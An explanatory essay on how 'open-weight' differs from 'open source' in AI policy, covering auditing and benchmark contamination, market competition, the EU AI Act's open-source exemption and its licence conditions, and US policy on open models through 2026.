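In 2026, the debate over misuse was still about weights. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Mozilla, urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accepted that open weights carry risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

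Governments also have less time to prepare than they did. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy estimated the general gap at about a year and a half. The two estimates measure different things, but neither depends on how the models are licensed.

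The difference between open weights and open source matters more for unintended harm than for deliberate misuse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told NTIA to separate deliberate misuse from harms the model's operator doesn't want, such as a security flaw in a model used by a power company. The agency expected responsibly developed open models to be less prone to harm, on the whole, than models the public can't audit. How well the public can audit a model depends on what the developer released besides the weights.

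### Auditing and research

NTIA called access to weights "necessary for most useful testing" of foundation models but "insufficient for conducting more exhaustive testing". It also listed weights, data and source code together as critical to holding developers accountable. This is one of the clearest places in the report where open weights fall short of open source.

An auditor with the weights can repeat a test thousands of times on an unchanging version of the model and study its internal workings. Saying that an audit requires the weights is perhaps too strong, since researchers find plenty of faults in closed models just by querying them, but it is easier to defend the claim that the weights alone are insufficient.

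For example, someone who has only a model's weights can't tell for certain whether the developer trained it on the questions later used to test it. Developers advertise their models' scores on public tests. If the training data included the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memorization instead of skill.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this problem in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half the questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 4%. On a test published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none.

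This is strong evidence that the test had leaked into the training data, and the researchers got it without seeing that data. But it is still an inference, because outsiders can't check which questions Alibaba's data contained, how often they appeared, or whether the answers were included. A model that can't reproduce a test may still have been trained on it, since models learn from much more text than they can reproduce.

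With OLMo, a researcher can search the public training data for the test questions. A search for exact wording would miss translated or rephrased questions, so even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. A hospital choosing between two models on their published scores still has a reason to prefer the one with public training data. If neither has it, the hospital could test both on its own unpublished cases.

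Auditors don't always need the developer to publish everything. *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes arrangements in which an independent organisation grants access to particular research projects. A regulator could also inspect training data in confidence. So the difference between open weights and open source matters most to people without such access, including most academics, journalists and small customers.

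### Competition

NTIA warned that if developers publish only the weights, and nobody takes other steps to help competitors, the market may look more competitive than it is while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. A government that wants more competition in AI could therefore wrongly conclude that the market is healthy by counting the models anyone can download.

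Some of the comments behind this warning are about what separates open source from open weights. The Alliance for Trust in AI doubted that weights alone give people enough information to significantly change what they can build. Intel credited almost all innovation in AI so far to openly available infrastructure, including information about datasets and model design. In a passage on scientific research, NTIA cited the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which said the benefits of open models "can best be realized" if training data is also widely available and licences aren't restrictive.

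These were opinions rather than measurements, and NTIA hedged its own conclusion, writing that the benefits "may vary" with what else is available. But a licence could matter. For example, a start-up can't sell a product built on a model whose licence allows only research. The user limit in Meta's licence wouldn't affect the start-up, but it does restrict the large companies best placed to challenge Meta. NTIA noted that a company can release an open model to win users early and create "future licensing opportunities", and cited a news story about Meta's plan to charge the largest cloud companies for Llama 2.

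Open source wouldn't fix the whole problem either, because a permissive licence and a public dataset are little help to a university that can't afford to train a large model. NTIA cited research by David Widder and colleagues, who found that the cost of computing limits the reuse of even the most open systems. It estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the government had sought $2.6 billion over six years for a national AI research resource.

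NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the web version of this chapter, also notes that today's dominant technology companies grew up in an era that embraced open source software. Open weights can still help companies that build products on existing models, by saving them the cost of training their own. An agency concerned only with those products could reasonably ignore the training data, though it would still need to read the licence.

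### The European Union's open source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, the terms of a licence can change a developer's legal duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

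The EU AI Act excuses providers of some open source models from documentation duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. A provider that only makes the weights downloadable does not qualify.

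In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained which licences count. A licence does not qualify if it:

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use
- forbids redistribution
- requires extra permission above a certain number of users
- requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses.

The provider can't charge for the model either. The Commission also treats some indirect arrangements as payment, such as offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising, but it allows optional paid support.

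The guidelines are less clear about licences that ban harmful uses. The Commission first wrote that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing the model under comparable conditions. It then accepted "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. A licence like BLOOM's fails the Open Source Definition but might qualify for the EU exemption, depending on the uses it bans.

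The EU exemption requires more than open weights, but it doesn't require developers to publish their training data. The Commission reasoned that an open source licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data, so these providers must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. A model like DeepSeek-R1, with a permissive licence and private training data, could therefore count as open source for this exemption but not under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition.

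None of this relief applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must meet all the ordinary duties and some extra ones, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists as risk management, model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Excluding these models from the relief makes sense because a licence does little to prevent misuse.

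Two American companies might each train a model with 10^24 calculations, a tenth of that threshold, and offer the weights in Europe for free. One uses the Apache 2.0 licence, while the other's licence copies Meta's limit on large companies. If the first publishes the required information, it needs no EU representative and no technical file for regulators. The second needs both, even if its model is otherwise identical. If it assumed that "open-weight" and "open source" mean the same thing, it could wrongly conclude that it was exempt too.

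Such a mistake can now be expensive. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission confirms in its web summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, that they will guide enforcement.

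The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to rules for high-risk AI systems the law's most consequential change. That delay doesn't cover the duties discussed here. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, negotiators kept the original timetable for Article 53, which contains most of these duties and the main exemption. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL also told its members not to read the Omnibus as a general slowdown in enforcement.

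### US policy since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had mandated NTIA's report. The report was only advisory, so it contained no rules to repeal.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Naming both terms suggests its writers knew they were different. But the plan described the two together, as models that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify, and never explained the difference. It also gave NTIA the job of helping smaller businesses adopt both. A headline saying the White House embraced open source AI was wrong in July 2024 but would have been roughly right a year later.

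The government's next major policy in this area depended on whether a model's weights were open. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the resulting framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption and put "open" in quotation marks.

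Ramkumar relied on people familiar with the framework, so its exact definition of an open model remains unclear. By their account, a US company that publishes its weights under a restrictive licence avoids the American review, but the same licence would disqualify it from the European exemption. "Open-weight" is the right term for the American rule and "open source" for the European one.

US usage has since moved towards the narrower term, "open weights", though not completely. IBM and Mozilla, which praised NTIA in 2024 for recognising open source AI, signed the July 2026 statement on open weights. Nextgov, which had reported that NTIA wanted the government to embrace "open-source code", used "open-weight" when it covered the Business Software Alliance's lobbying of Congress in December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). *An American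 Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a proposal for legal protection from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, is also about open weights.

"Open source" remains common in news about Congress. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote "US open-source models" and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If Congress ever offers money or contracts to developers of open source models, whether a company with a licence like Meta's qualifies will depend on the definition Congress adopts.
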